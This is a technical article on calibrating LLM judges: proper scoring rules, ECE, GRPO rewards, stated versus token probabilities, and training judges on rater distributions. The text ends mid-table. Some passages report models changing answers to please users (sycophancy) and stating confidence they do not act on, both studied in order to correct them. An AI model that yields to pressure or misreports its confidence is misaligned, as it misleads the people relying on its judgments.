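A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, raters should approve of about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of approval. Sharpness is how concentrated the judge's distributions are. Gneiting and Raftery point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. They describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

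The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the judge's N reports into bins, often ten of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average report in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of reports in bin b. A calibrated judge has an ECE near zero, but so can a judge that knows nothing about individual answers. Imagine that raters approve of half of all answers. In one half of the collection they approve of 90%, and in the other half they approve of 10%. Three judges report as follows.

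| Judge | Report for the better half | Report for the worse half | ECE | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| Honest | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

ECE ranks the uninformative judge level with the honest one and ahead of the overconfident one. The Brier loss ranks the overconfident judge far ahead of the uninformative judge, because it at least separates good answers from bad ones. A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, splits the loss into three parts:

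Brier loss = average squared calibration gap − resolution + base uncertainty.

Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's approval rate and the overall rate. Base uncertainty is the loss from always reporting the overall rate. The overconfident judge's loss is 0.0081 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.0981. A proper score penalizes miscalibration and rewards a judge for separating items with different approval rates. For a calibrated judge, greater resolution means sharper reports. The items limit how sharp an honest report can be, and even the most skilled judge could not justify a narrower report than half and half for answer B.

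Brier discussed both elements in 1950. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained more often when forecasters gave rain a higher chance, but their stated chances were too high. When they gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it fell only half the time. Brier added that matching the observed frequencies was not enough, because forecasts near 0 or 100% were the most useful.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the corresponding criticism of ECE. A model can push ECE toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, which doesn't work with the Brier score. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. The paper still recommends that developers publish some measure of calibration, because none of the nine recent model reports it reviewed did so, including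 those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ECE is useful for diagnosing miscalibration, but a judge trained only to minimize it could stop distinguishing between answers.

### Learning from one rating per item

In principle, a judge can learn how raters divide from a single rating of each answer. Suppose 70% of raters would approve of an answer, and the developer asks one rater chosen at random. The label will be 0 or 1, but the expected Brier loss of a report p is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at p = 0.7. Averaging the labels of ten raters would cut the second term to 0.021 and make training less noisy, without changing the best report.

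Li and colleagues prove this for judges that state the probability that raters prefer the second of two answers. If a judge can express the correct share for every pair, the reports that maximize its expected reward are those shares. With a capped logarithmic reward, the same holds up to the cap. The result concerns expected reward over fresh labels. In a small dataset, a large judge that sees the same pair repeatedly can memorize its label and report 0 or 1. To learn the share, it has to generalize across pairs on which raters divide in similar ways.

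A judge can't learn to distinguish disagreement among raters from its own ignorance if each item has only one label, because a 50/50 report on answer B has the same expected score in either case. Two ratings of the same answer would help, since they match half the time if raters split evenly and every time if raters agree. A developer could ask the judge for the probability that the two ratings match and score that with the Brier rule too.

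The label also determines what the judge learns to predict. In the earlier medicine example, raters without medical training gave 20% threes and 80% fours to an answer whose dose had a 70% chance of being right. The table gives the expected ranked probability score of two reports, first when a rater supplies the label and then when a pharmacist checks the dose and gives a 5 or a 1.

| Report | Rater's label | Pharmacist's label |
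|---|---|---|
| The raters' distribution: 20% on 3, 80% on 4 | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| The belief about the dose: 30% on 1, 70% on 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With ordinary raters, a judge that warns about the dose loses about five times as much as one that predicts the raters' approval. A strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to an honest prediction of the labels, and if nobody checks the dose, those labels record only what raters say. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the raters, producing the training labels while playing randomly chosen personas, so the ideal judge would predict how those personas vote.

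### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but a judge in training never reaches it exactly, and the rules differ in how heavily they penalize different mistakes. Suppose an event happens, and one forecast gave it a 10% chance while another gave it 1%. The logarithmic rule scores the 10% forecast 2.30 points better, a gap about 13 times as large as the one between forecasts of 60% and 50%. Under the Brier rule, the gap between 10% and 1% is only about twice the gap between 60% and 50%.

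Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast news events such as elections and ceasefires, using 7,076 yes/no questions for training and 965 for the final test. The model read news from before a cutoff date, reasoned, and stated a probability. A scoring rule computed the reward from that probability and the known outcome. Although the task is forecasting, the set-up is the same as for a judge that states the probability of a yes/no verdict and receives one label.

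Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of the model with the same data and settings but different rewards. The rewards were the logarithmic rule, the Brier rule, the spherical rule, and two members of the "beta" family. The spherical rule divides the probability of the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). A beta rule sets which part of the probability range matters most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

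| Training reward | Brier loss | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier loss of about 0.204. Training improved the model whichever reward was used. Beta(8,8) helped calibration least, which makes sense because it hardly distinguishes a 5% forecast from a 15% one, and most of the events didn't happen.

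The Brier reward's narrow lead over the logarithmic reward in Brier loss and AUROC disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained each version three times from different random seeds. The logarithmic reward had the slightly lower average Brier loss, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the two had identical average AUROC. Their errors did differ consistently. According to a statistical model, more of the Brier-trained forecasters' skill came from information about the outcomes, while the forecasts from logarithmic training had less bias and less random noise. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low noise is more valuable when someone acts on a single forecast, and that information is more valuable for ranking cases. If this also holds for judges, a developer who can make only one call per answer has a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. The evidence comes from one model and one set of questions,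 and the other three rewards had only one training run each.

A proper rule can easily lose its effect during training. Turtel and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, to keep the rule's original scale. They also left out the KL penalty so that it wouldn't compete with the scoring rule.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, can make training favor overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. After the division, the forecast that scores better on the actual outcome always gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 0.9 forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favors it over the honest forecast of 0.7.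 With Brier rewards and no division, the 0.9 forecast gets +0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't. Its average is then −0.02, so training favors the honest forecast. The division causes much the same problem in larger groups when the forecasts are close together, because it removes the difference in size between a small gain and a large loss.

### How a proper score can erase the token spread

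A judge that writes "70%" expresses its doubt in the number. It also has a probability for each number it could have written, and one might expect that token-based distribution to widen when the judge is unsure. Training can remove this connection. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune models to state their confidence using what they call the tokenized Brier score. Let w_i be the model's probability of writing confidence c_i, which runs from 0 to 100%, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The loss is

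Σ w_i (y − c_i)².

Now suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Taking the expectation over y gives

0.21 + Σ w_i (c_i − 0.7)².

Each number the model can write has a fixed expected loss, and the model's overall expected loss is the average of these, weighted by its token probabilities. It does best by putting all the weight on the number with the lowest expected loss, which is "70%" when the true probability is 0.7. A model that writes "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3 has the right average, but its expected loss is 0.42 instead of 0.21. The extra 0.21 is the variance of the number it writes. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore prove that their loss is proper for the stated confidence, in the sense that a model that minimizes it always writes the available number closest to the true probability.

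The loss is improper as a score for the token distribution itself. Gneiting and Raftery analyze a loss of the same form and find that a forecaster does best by putting all its probability on the mean of its distribution. If a developer applied such a loss directly to ratings from 1 to 5, the expected loss for answer B would be 8 for the true half-and-half distribution, 6 for a uniform distribution, and 4 for certainty in a 3. The ranked probability score puts these three in the opposite order.

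The same thing happens when reinforcement learning rewards only the number a judge writes. Li and colleagues prove that any randomness in that number lowers the expected reward, so an ideal judge states the same probability on every run. An operator who reruns such a judge, or reads the probabilities of its number tokens, will see almost no spread even for an answer on which raters are evenly divided. The stated probability still reflects the raters' disagreement. To keep a meaningful spread in the rating tokens, a developer must score the whole token distribution with a strictly proper rule. Ordinary fine-tuning on ratings from randomly chosen raters does this, because its usual loss is the logarithmic rule.

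ConfTuner makes stated confidence more accurate. Using 2,000 training examples, it cut the average ECE of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on five question-answering datasets from 0.277 to 0.108. The improvement was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.378 to 0.287. In a test closer to judging, a tuned Llama model estimated whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own estimates. However, GPT-4o also graded the answers on two of the five datasets, including the one used for training, so the smaller model partly learned to predict GPT-4o's verdicts.

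### Scoring answers without a known outcome

All of these rules need a rating or a fact to compare the report with. Truth-serum methods try to reward honesty when there is neither. The best known is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe its two-part score:

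score = log(actual share who gave your answer / predicted share) + prediction score.

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is a logarithmic rule that is highest when a respondent's forecast matches the actual shares. Suppose 40% of respondents call an answer faulty, but everyone predicted that 20% would. Those who called it faulty earn log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 from the first part of the score, and those who called it sound earn log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. Under the method's assumptions, people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect it to turn out more popular than the group predicted. This gives them a reason to report it honestly. The argument requires a large group with shared background beliefs, in which each person's opinion is evidence about everyone else's.

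To stop a model from changing its answers to please users, Mytsyk and colleagues used the score as a GRPO reward, with a group of the model's own samples as the respondents. On true/false questions, the model gave in to pressure 4% of the time after training, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training needed no answer key. But the method elicits the model's own belief, so it rewards an honest report even when that belief is wrong.

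## Calibration of stated and token-based distributions

An operator can read a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of its score tokens or ask the judge to state probabilities in its answer. Few judges have been trained to report either, so the operator has to find out which is more accurate. Published comparisons disagree, partly because they check the probabilities against different things.

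### What counts as the right probability

Some studies use questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems. Others use a rater distribution, such as the share of survey respondents who chose each option. Others collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority label.

Majority labels make calibration measurements misleading when raters genuinely disagree. Suppose 70% of all raters would approve of each answer in a collection. One judge reports a 70% chance of approval for every answer, and another reports 100%. The table shows how far each judge's reported chance is from the observed approval rate when a randomly chosen panel votes on each answer.

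| Label for each answer | Labels that say "approve" | Gap for the 70% judge | Gap for the 100% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 70% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Majority of three | 78% | 8 points | 22 points |
| Majority of five | 84% | 14 points | 16 points |
| Majority of 101 | Nearly 100% | 30 points | 0 points |

The raters have the same opinions in every row, but the judge that describes them exactly looks worse as the panel grows. With 101 raters, it appears badly underconfident, while the judge that ignores 30% of the population appears perfect. This is because the judges are being scored on whether most of a panel will approve, which depends on the panel's size, rather than on what share of raters approve. Baan and colleagues objected in 2022 to measuring calibration against majority labels for a similar reason.

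Majority labels work better when there is a right answer and raters only occasionally miss it by mistake, because a larger panel then gets closer to the truth. But a calibration score doesn't show whether a judge is in this situation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard metrics treat uncertainty from disagreement and uncertainty from ignorance alike, although the two call for different responses.

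When raters disagree, a developer can compare the judge's distribution with theirs. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a judge gives 10%, 60% and 30% to scores of 3, 4 and 5, and the raters divide 20%, 40% and 40%, the distance is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so 20% of the judge's probability would have to move to other scores to match the raters.

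The measure needs many raters per item, because the distribution of scores in a small sample differs from that of the population. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, estimated this effect for survey questions. Samples of 30 random draws from the true distribution of answers differed from it by 0.115 on average. A judge tested against 30 raters per item could therefore report the population's views perfectly and still appear off by about that much.

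### Two comparisons that favour stated probabilities

The test closest to ordinary judging comes from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. For each of 490 pairs of answers, Landesberg obtained two probabilities that answer A was better than answer B. For the token-based probability, the judge had to output "A" or "B", and Landesberg rescaled the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to 1. For the stated probability, the judge wrote down a number. Landesberg then sorted the probabilities into five bins and counted how often A was better according to the dataset's reference scores. These scores give one fixed verdict per pair, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality.

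| Range of the report | Average stated probability | A was better | Average token probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The gap between reported probability and outcome averaged 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average counts every bin equally, whereas ECE gives more weight to bins with more reports. Most of the token probabilities were in the first or last bin, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE was probably above 0.27. Even with stated probabilities, A was better less than half the time when the judge put its chances at about 69%. In another test with 500 prompts, Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score,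 and only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score.

Landesberg's explanation is that a judge told to output only a letter becomes very confident in its choice, while asking for a probability makes it account for its uncertainty. A simpler reason to expect token probabilities near 0 and 1 is that a judge maximizes its chance of being right by always choosing the answer it estimates is more likely to be better. If it estimates a 60% chance that A is better, it should choose A every time. Its probability of writing "A" would then be close to 1 and would not measure its 60% estimate.

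Meister and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared models' predictions with the distributions of human answers. They asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country answered survey questions from two datasets. A third dataset recorded how likely 346 annotators said they were to read various books. Each model gave its prediction in up to three ways: through the probabilities of the answer letters, by writing 30 letters as if 30 people had replied, or by stating a percentage for each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

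| Model | Stated | 30 written letters | Token-based | Token-based after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363. All three uncorrected token-based distributions scored worse than that, and all five stated distributions scored better.

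Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the difference. In a simpler experiment, Meister and colleagues told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate one flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias it had been given, even though it could write that bias down correctly. This fits the experiments by Gu and colleagues discussed earlier, in which models could describe a distribution correctly but could not sample from it.

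The models are now old, and predicting a survey is a different task from grading an answer. Later work has adopted the stated method without repeating the comparison. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared stated distributions with World Values Survey responses from 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, on a measure that accounts for the distance between options and where 1 is a perfect match.

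The match depended on whose opinions the model was describing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised GPT-4's match score for Chinese respondents from 0.815 to 0.853. An operator who wants a judge to predict a rater distribution should therefore specify which raters, and check the prediction against people from that group.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

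A model that answers an open question can also list several possible answers with a probability for each. Considering alternatives may make it less confident in its first answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) is the best-known early study of stated confidence. It compared stated probabilities with how often each answer appeared in ten samples, because many of the models did not provide token probabilities. Results varied by model family. Claude 1 was worse than the GPT models at stating its confidence, while Claude 2's stated probabilities were consistently better than its sampled ones.

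In the research summarised in Jhang (2026), *Hearsay or Fact?*, GPT-4 was better calibrated with four guesses than with one on two question sets, SciQ and TruthfulQA, but worse on a third, TriviaQA. In later experiments, models had to state a full probability distribution over candidate answers. This improved the Brier score and ECE on several datasets with a closed set of answers, and smaller models gained more. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, it made both measures worse for Qwen3-4B.

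One possible reason is that a small model may not list the right answer to a hard maths problem. If its probabilities must add up to 1, it then has to divide all its confidence among wrong answers. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 doesn't have this problem, because the list contains every score it can give. The evidence from closed sets of answers is therefore more relevant to judging than the failure on OlympiadBench.

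A list of candidates needs its own calibration test. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) measures the calibration of the top answer and also of the set as a whole. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence that the set contains it is the sum of the candidates' probabilities. If several can be right, the formula is

set confidence = 1 − Π (1 − q_i),

where q_i is the probability of candidate i. Two candidates with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give a set confidence of 0.8 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. The second formula assumes that the candidates are right or wrong independently, which may not hold for answers from the same model.

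Jhang tested a related idea in which a model gives five estimates of one probability and a weight for each, and the operator uses the weighted average. The models estimated how likely a statement was to be true, before and after reading one more sentence of evidence. In all 15 set-ups, the five-estimate format gave fewer answers at the very ends of the scale. The share of these answers fell from 24.0% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 38.8% to 22.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort.

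But in 14 of the 15 set-ups, the estimates also moved less, by up to 13.7 percentage points, when the evidence changed. The dataset records only whether the new sentence should raise or lower the probability, so there was no correct probability to compare the estimates with. Fewer extreme answers may mean that the model is better calibrated, or just that it hedges.

### How much temperature scaling repairs

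An operator who has some labelled examples can correct overconfident token probabilities after the judge has produced them. Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, but the operator chooses the T that best fits the labels. A T above 1 spreads the distribution out. For a yes/no verdict,

p′ = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

Landesberg did not try this, but the figures above show roughly what it could do. With T = 6, the average token probability of 0.98 would become 0.66, and 0.03 would become 0.36. Both are within 0.05 of how often A was better in those bins. Adjusting T alone would therefore remove most of the error in the bins that hold most of the token probabilities. The corrected judge would be better calibrated but no more informative, since nearly all of its probabilities would lie between about 0.36 and 0.66.

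Meister and colleagues tested temperature scaling. It closed 97% of the gap between token-based and stated distributions for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4, but only 10% for Llama 3 70B, probably because they chose the wrong temperature for Llama. As the temperature rises, every distribution approaches equal probabilities, which scored 0.363, so some temperature must do at least about that well. Llama's score after scaling was worse, at 0.469.

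The comparison also gives the token-based distributions an advantage, because the stated ones were not corrected. An operator who has labels to fit a temperature can use the same labels to adjust the stated numbers.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how yes/no probabilities rank answers. A wrong answer that had a higher probability than a right one still does after scaling, so the AUROC stays the same. On a scale with more than two scores, each answer's most likely score stays the same, but the order of two answers' means may change. Suppose one answer has all of its probability on a 4, and another has 80% on a 5 and 20% on a 1. Their means are 4.0 and 4.2. With T = 2, the first mean stays at 4.0 and the second falls to 3.7. A developer who uses the mean as a reward should therefore check that scaling improves the ranking of answers as well as the calibration.

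### The same answer in a different prompt

A comparison of stated and token probabilities can favor either one, depending on where the researcher reads the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence in the same reply. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and measured the probability of the answer text after different prompts, averaging over its tokens so that longer answers weren't at a disadvantage.

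In one case the prompt contained only the question, and in another it was the original prompt, which asked for a short guess and a probability.

| Average over 20 combinations | Stated | Token-based, question only | Token-based, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The two token-based methods have almost the same ECE but are miscalibrated in opposite directions. The average token probability was 0.149 after the question alone, usually well below the share of correct answers. It was 0.732 after the original prompt, and always too high. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probability after the question alone, but worse than the token probability after the original prompt.

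In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt changed which method had the better ECE, by more than chance would explain. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large. Most of the change came from the instructions. Adding a request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, removed the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence.

These results show that stated probabilities are not always better calibrated. They had the worst average ECE in the table because the models were usually overconfident. Stated confidence averaged 0.91 for correct answers and 0.81 for wrong ones.

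Judges may be less sensitive to the prompt than this, because a score is usually a single token from a short list. When Kim and Kang had the models answer multiple-choice questions with one letter, the change in prompt shifted the ECE comparison by 0.057 or less for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the shift was 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to what a judge does, the models estimated the probability that an answer from elsewhere was correct. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It got the same confidence in 46% of pairs and less in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing one correct form of an answer with another had a larger effect, raising confidence by 0.114. The main experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters and allowed no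 reasoning before the answer, so a strong judge should do better. Still, a model that is well calibrated on its own answers may not be when it judges someone else's.

Changing the prompt also makes a previously fitted correction less accurate. Kim and Kang fitted a flexible calibration curve to the token probabilities from each prompt. With its own prompt, each curve gave an average Brier loss of 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. Swapping the curves between prompts raised the loss by 0.124 and 0.149 respectively. An operator who rewrites a judge's rubric or output format should therefore refit the temperature.

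### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A stated probability may be accurate on average and still omit information the model has. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in four medical diagnosis tasks. A model read a patient's details and stated the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

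The test compares patients with the same stated probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 20 of them and rules it out for the other 80. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the disease, both groups should have heart disease at the same rate. If the rate is higher among the diagnosed patients, the model's decision used information that wasn't reflected in the stated probability.

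Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much there was, they trained a separate statistical model to predict the illness from the stated probability, then added the decision as a second input. This reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, but only half of the combinations showed a clear improvement. The strongest models' stated probabilities therefore left out some information, but usually not much.

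Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not solve the problem, as expected, because recalibration gives all patients with a stated 30% the same new number. An operator can run the same test on a judge by asking for a probability and a pass/fail verdict in separate calls. If the verdict helps to predict the correct label, a model that combines the two will predict it better than either alone.

Models can also fail to act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three question sets, so that leaving uncertain questions unanswered became the better choice. Stated confidence remained about as well calibrated as before, but the models did not abstain as they should have. This is a reason for the operator to ask the judge for a probability and apply the threshold in code, instead of asking the judge to withhold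 a verdict when it is unsure.

### Signals inside the model

The stated and token-based probabilities may both omit useful information that the model has computed. Before it produces a verdict, a model computes thousands of internal values, called activations, and condenses them into token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder tested whether this step loses useful information. They used the three open models and the yes/no judgments of maths solutions described earlier, and checked the results against the correct answers.

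They recorded the output of each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier in the text) at the point where the verdict would appear. Using labelled training problems, they selected the 32 heads that best separated right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict correctness from those heads' outputs.

Gulati and Wunder compared the probe with the judge's yes-probability by supposing that a reviewer could check only the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores. The probe found more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4). With Gemma 3 on school-level problems, the probe found 49% of the errors, compared with 26% for the yes-probability.

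The probe's advantage did not always show up in AUROC. For Qwen2.5 on the same problems, the probe found 40% of the errors and the token probability found 31%, even though the probe's AUROC was lower (0.858 versus 0.873). This can happen because AUROC measures the ranking of all the solutions, while a reviewer with little time sees only the lowest-ranked ones.

The probe was much less reliable outside its training setting. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one maths dataset and tested it on the other, it had a lower AUROC than the judge's own token probability in five of six cases. For Llama 3.1 on the harder dataset, a probe trained on the easier one reached only 0.595, compared with 0.696 for the token probability and 0.865 for a probe trained on the harder dataset. The models' numerical precision and maximum solution length also differed between the datasets, so the change in problems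 may not be the only cause.

This is a particular concern for a reward judge because the policy's answers change during training, so a probe fitted at the start may soon be scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

### Which method to use

Stated probabilities are the better starting point for predicting how a group of people would rate an answer, because a prompt can ask for the distribution of their ratings directly. The operator should name the group in the prompt and compare the stated probabilities with real ratings, using enough raters per item to show how their ratings are spread.

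The choice between stated and token probabilities for predicting whether an answer is correct depends largely on whether labelled examples are available. With a few hundred labels, an operator can recalibrate both kinds of probability on half of them and compare Brier losses on the other half. This is fairer than comparing raw ECE because recalibration removes errors that a simple correction can fix, leaving differences in how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities may well perform better, especially if the judge answers with a single token and the operator reads that token's probability under the prompt the judge will use. They also avoid the rounding of stated numbers.

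Without labels, a stated probability is the safer choice for an operator who wants to read the number as a probability, because uncorrected token probabilities were much too extreme in Landesberg's test and in Meister and colleagues' surveys. But Kim and Kang's models were also overconfident in their stated probabilities, so a stated 90% should not be enough on its own to leave an important verdict unchecked.

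If the judge reasons before it scores, the token probabilities from a single run give too narrow a distribution to rely on. The operator can ask the judge to state a probability at the end, or average over several runs if the budget allows. A probe is worth the effort only if the judge is open-weight and the operator can regularly get new labels for the answers it is currently scoring.

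## Training judges to predict how human ratings are spread

Recalibration changes a judge's probabilities after the judge produces them. Training can also change which features of an answer the judge responds to, so it can correct wrong verdicts as well as overconfident ones. The choice of method depends mainly on how many ratings each training item has. Some datasets have five or more per item, which directly show how raters disagree, but most have only one.

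### Several ratings for each item

With several ratings per item, a developer can train the judge to reproduce the share of raters who gave each one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this with the judge's token-based distribution. Let p be the observed shares, q the judge's distribution and m the most common rating. The loss for one item is

α × KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) × (−log q(m)).

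The first term is how much more the judge loses under the logarithmic rule than it would by reporting p. The second is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on majority labels, which Chen and colleagues add to make training more stable. It also pulls the judge's prediction towards the majority label. The total loss is lowest when q equals α times the observed shares plus (1 − α) times a distribution that puts all its probability on m. With α at 0.8, the value that worked best in their tests, a judge that minimised this loss would report a 60/40 split as 68/32.

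The observed shares may differ greatly from the population's. If 20% of people would give a certain rating, five randomly chosen raters will all give something else 33% of the time. A judge that fits such shares exactly is partly learning who happened to rate each item. Chen and colleagues therefore train the judge on altered shares. Starting from the observed shares, p, their algorithm takes five small steps towards distributions that the judge's current prediction fits worst. After each step, it moves to the nearest valid distribution within a fixed distance of p. Training on the result makes the judge less dependent on the exact shares in the data.

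The preprint *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B as a judge. The judge decides whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI and MNLI, rates summaries in SummEval, and picks the better of two answers in MT-Bench. The table gives the KL divergence of the judge's predictions from the distribution of human judgments on test items, so lower is better.

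| Dataset | Ratings per item | Trained on majority labels | Trained on shares | Trained on altered shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5 | 0.715 | 0.334 | 0.324 |
| MNLI | 5 | 0.742 | 0.271 | 0.243 |
| SummEval | Several | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.525 |
| MT-Bench | 1 or more | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.675 |

The untrained judge's divergence ranged from 1.77 to 4.94. Training on shares helped most on the two datasets with five ratings per item. It made almost no difference on MT-Bench until Chen and colleagues altered the shares, probably because an MT-Bench item can have as few as one reviewer. When an item has only one rating, that rating's share is 100%, so the loss is the same as for a majority label.

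Training the judge on the share of people who gave each rating did not make it worse at predicting the most common rating. On SNLI, its accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 92.6% after training on majority labels. But when the judge writes an explanation, it still justifies only one sampled rating, not the rest of the distribution.

### One rating for each item

Li and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of labels is more useful when spread over many prompts or concentrated on fewer. They trained two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges. One training set had 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the other had 50,000 prompts with one label each. Every prompt came with two answers, and the judge had to state the probability that raters would prefer the second.

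On the first set, Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge learns to write the observed share, such as 0.7. That would not work on the second set, where every observed share is 0 or 1, because the judge would learn to write one of those two numbers. There they used GRPO with a Brier or logarithmic reward, both of which are highest on average when the judge reports the true probability. The judge writes 32 responses to each prompt, and a program extracts the probability from each one. The Brier reward is 1 minus the squared error, and an unreadable response scores 0. For the log reward, they limit the probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, and an unreadable response scores log 0.001, or about −6.9.

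Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, produced the ratings, using seven personas that included a safety advocate and a champion of concise writing. Li and colleagues gave an "everyday user" persona four times the weight of any other, so it accounted for about 40% of the votes.

They tested the judges on another 1,000 prompts, each with ten Gemini votes. In the table, "error" is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of those votes.

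| Method | Gemma: error | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: error | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained judge** | | | | |
| Stated | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 0.1823 | 0.1846 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 0.1571 | 0.1693 |
| Sampled, 30 runs | 0.1217 | 0.1374 | 0.1840 | 0.2075 |
| Token-based | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 0.1775 | 0.2102 |
| Token-based, temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 0.1529 |
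| **Trained judge** | | | | |
| Fine-tuned on shares | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 0.1341 |
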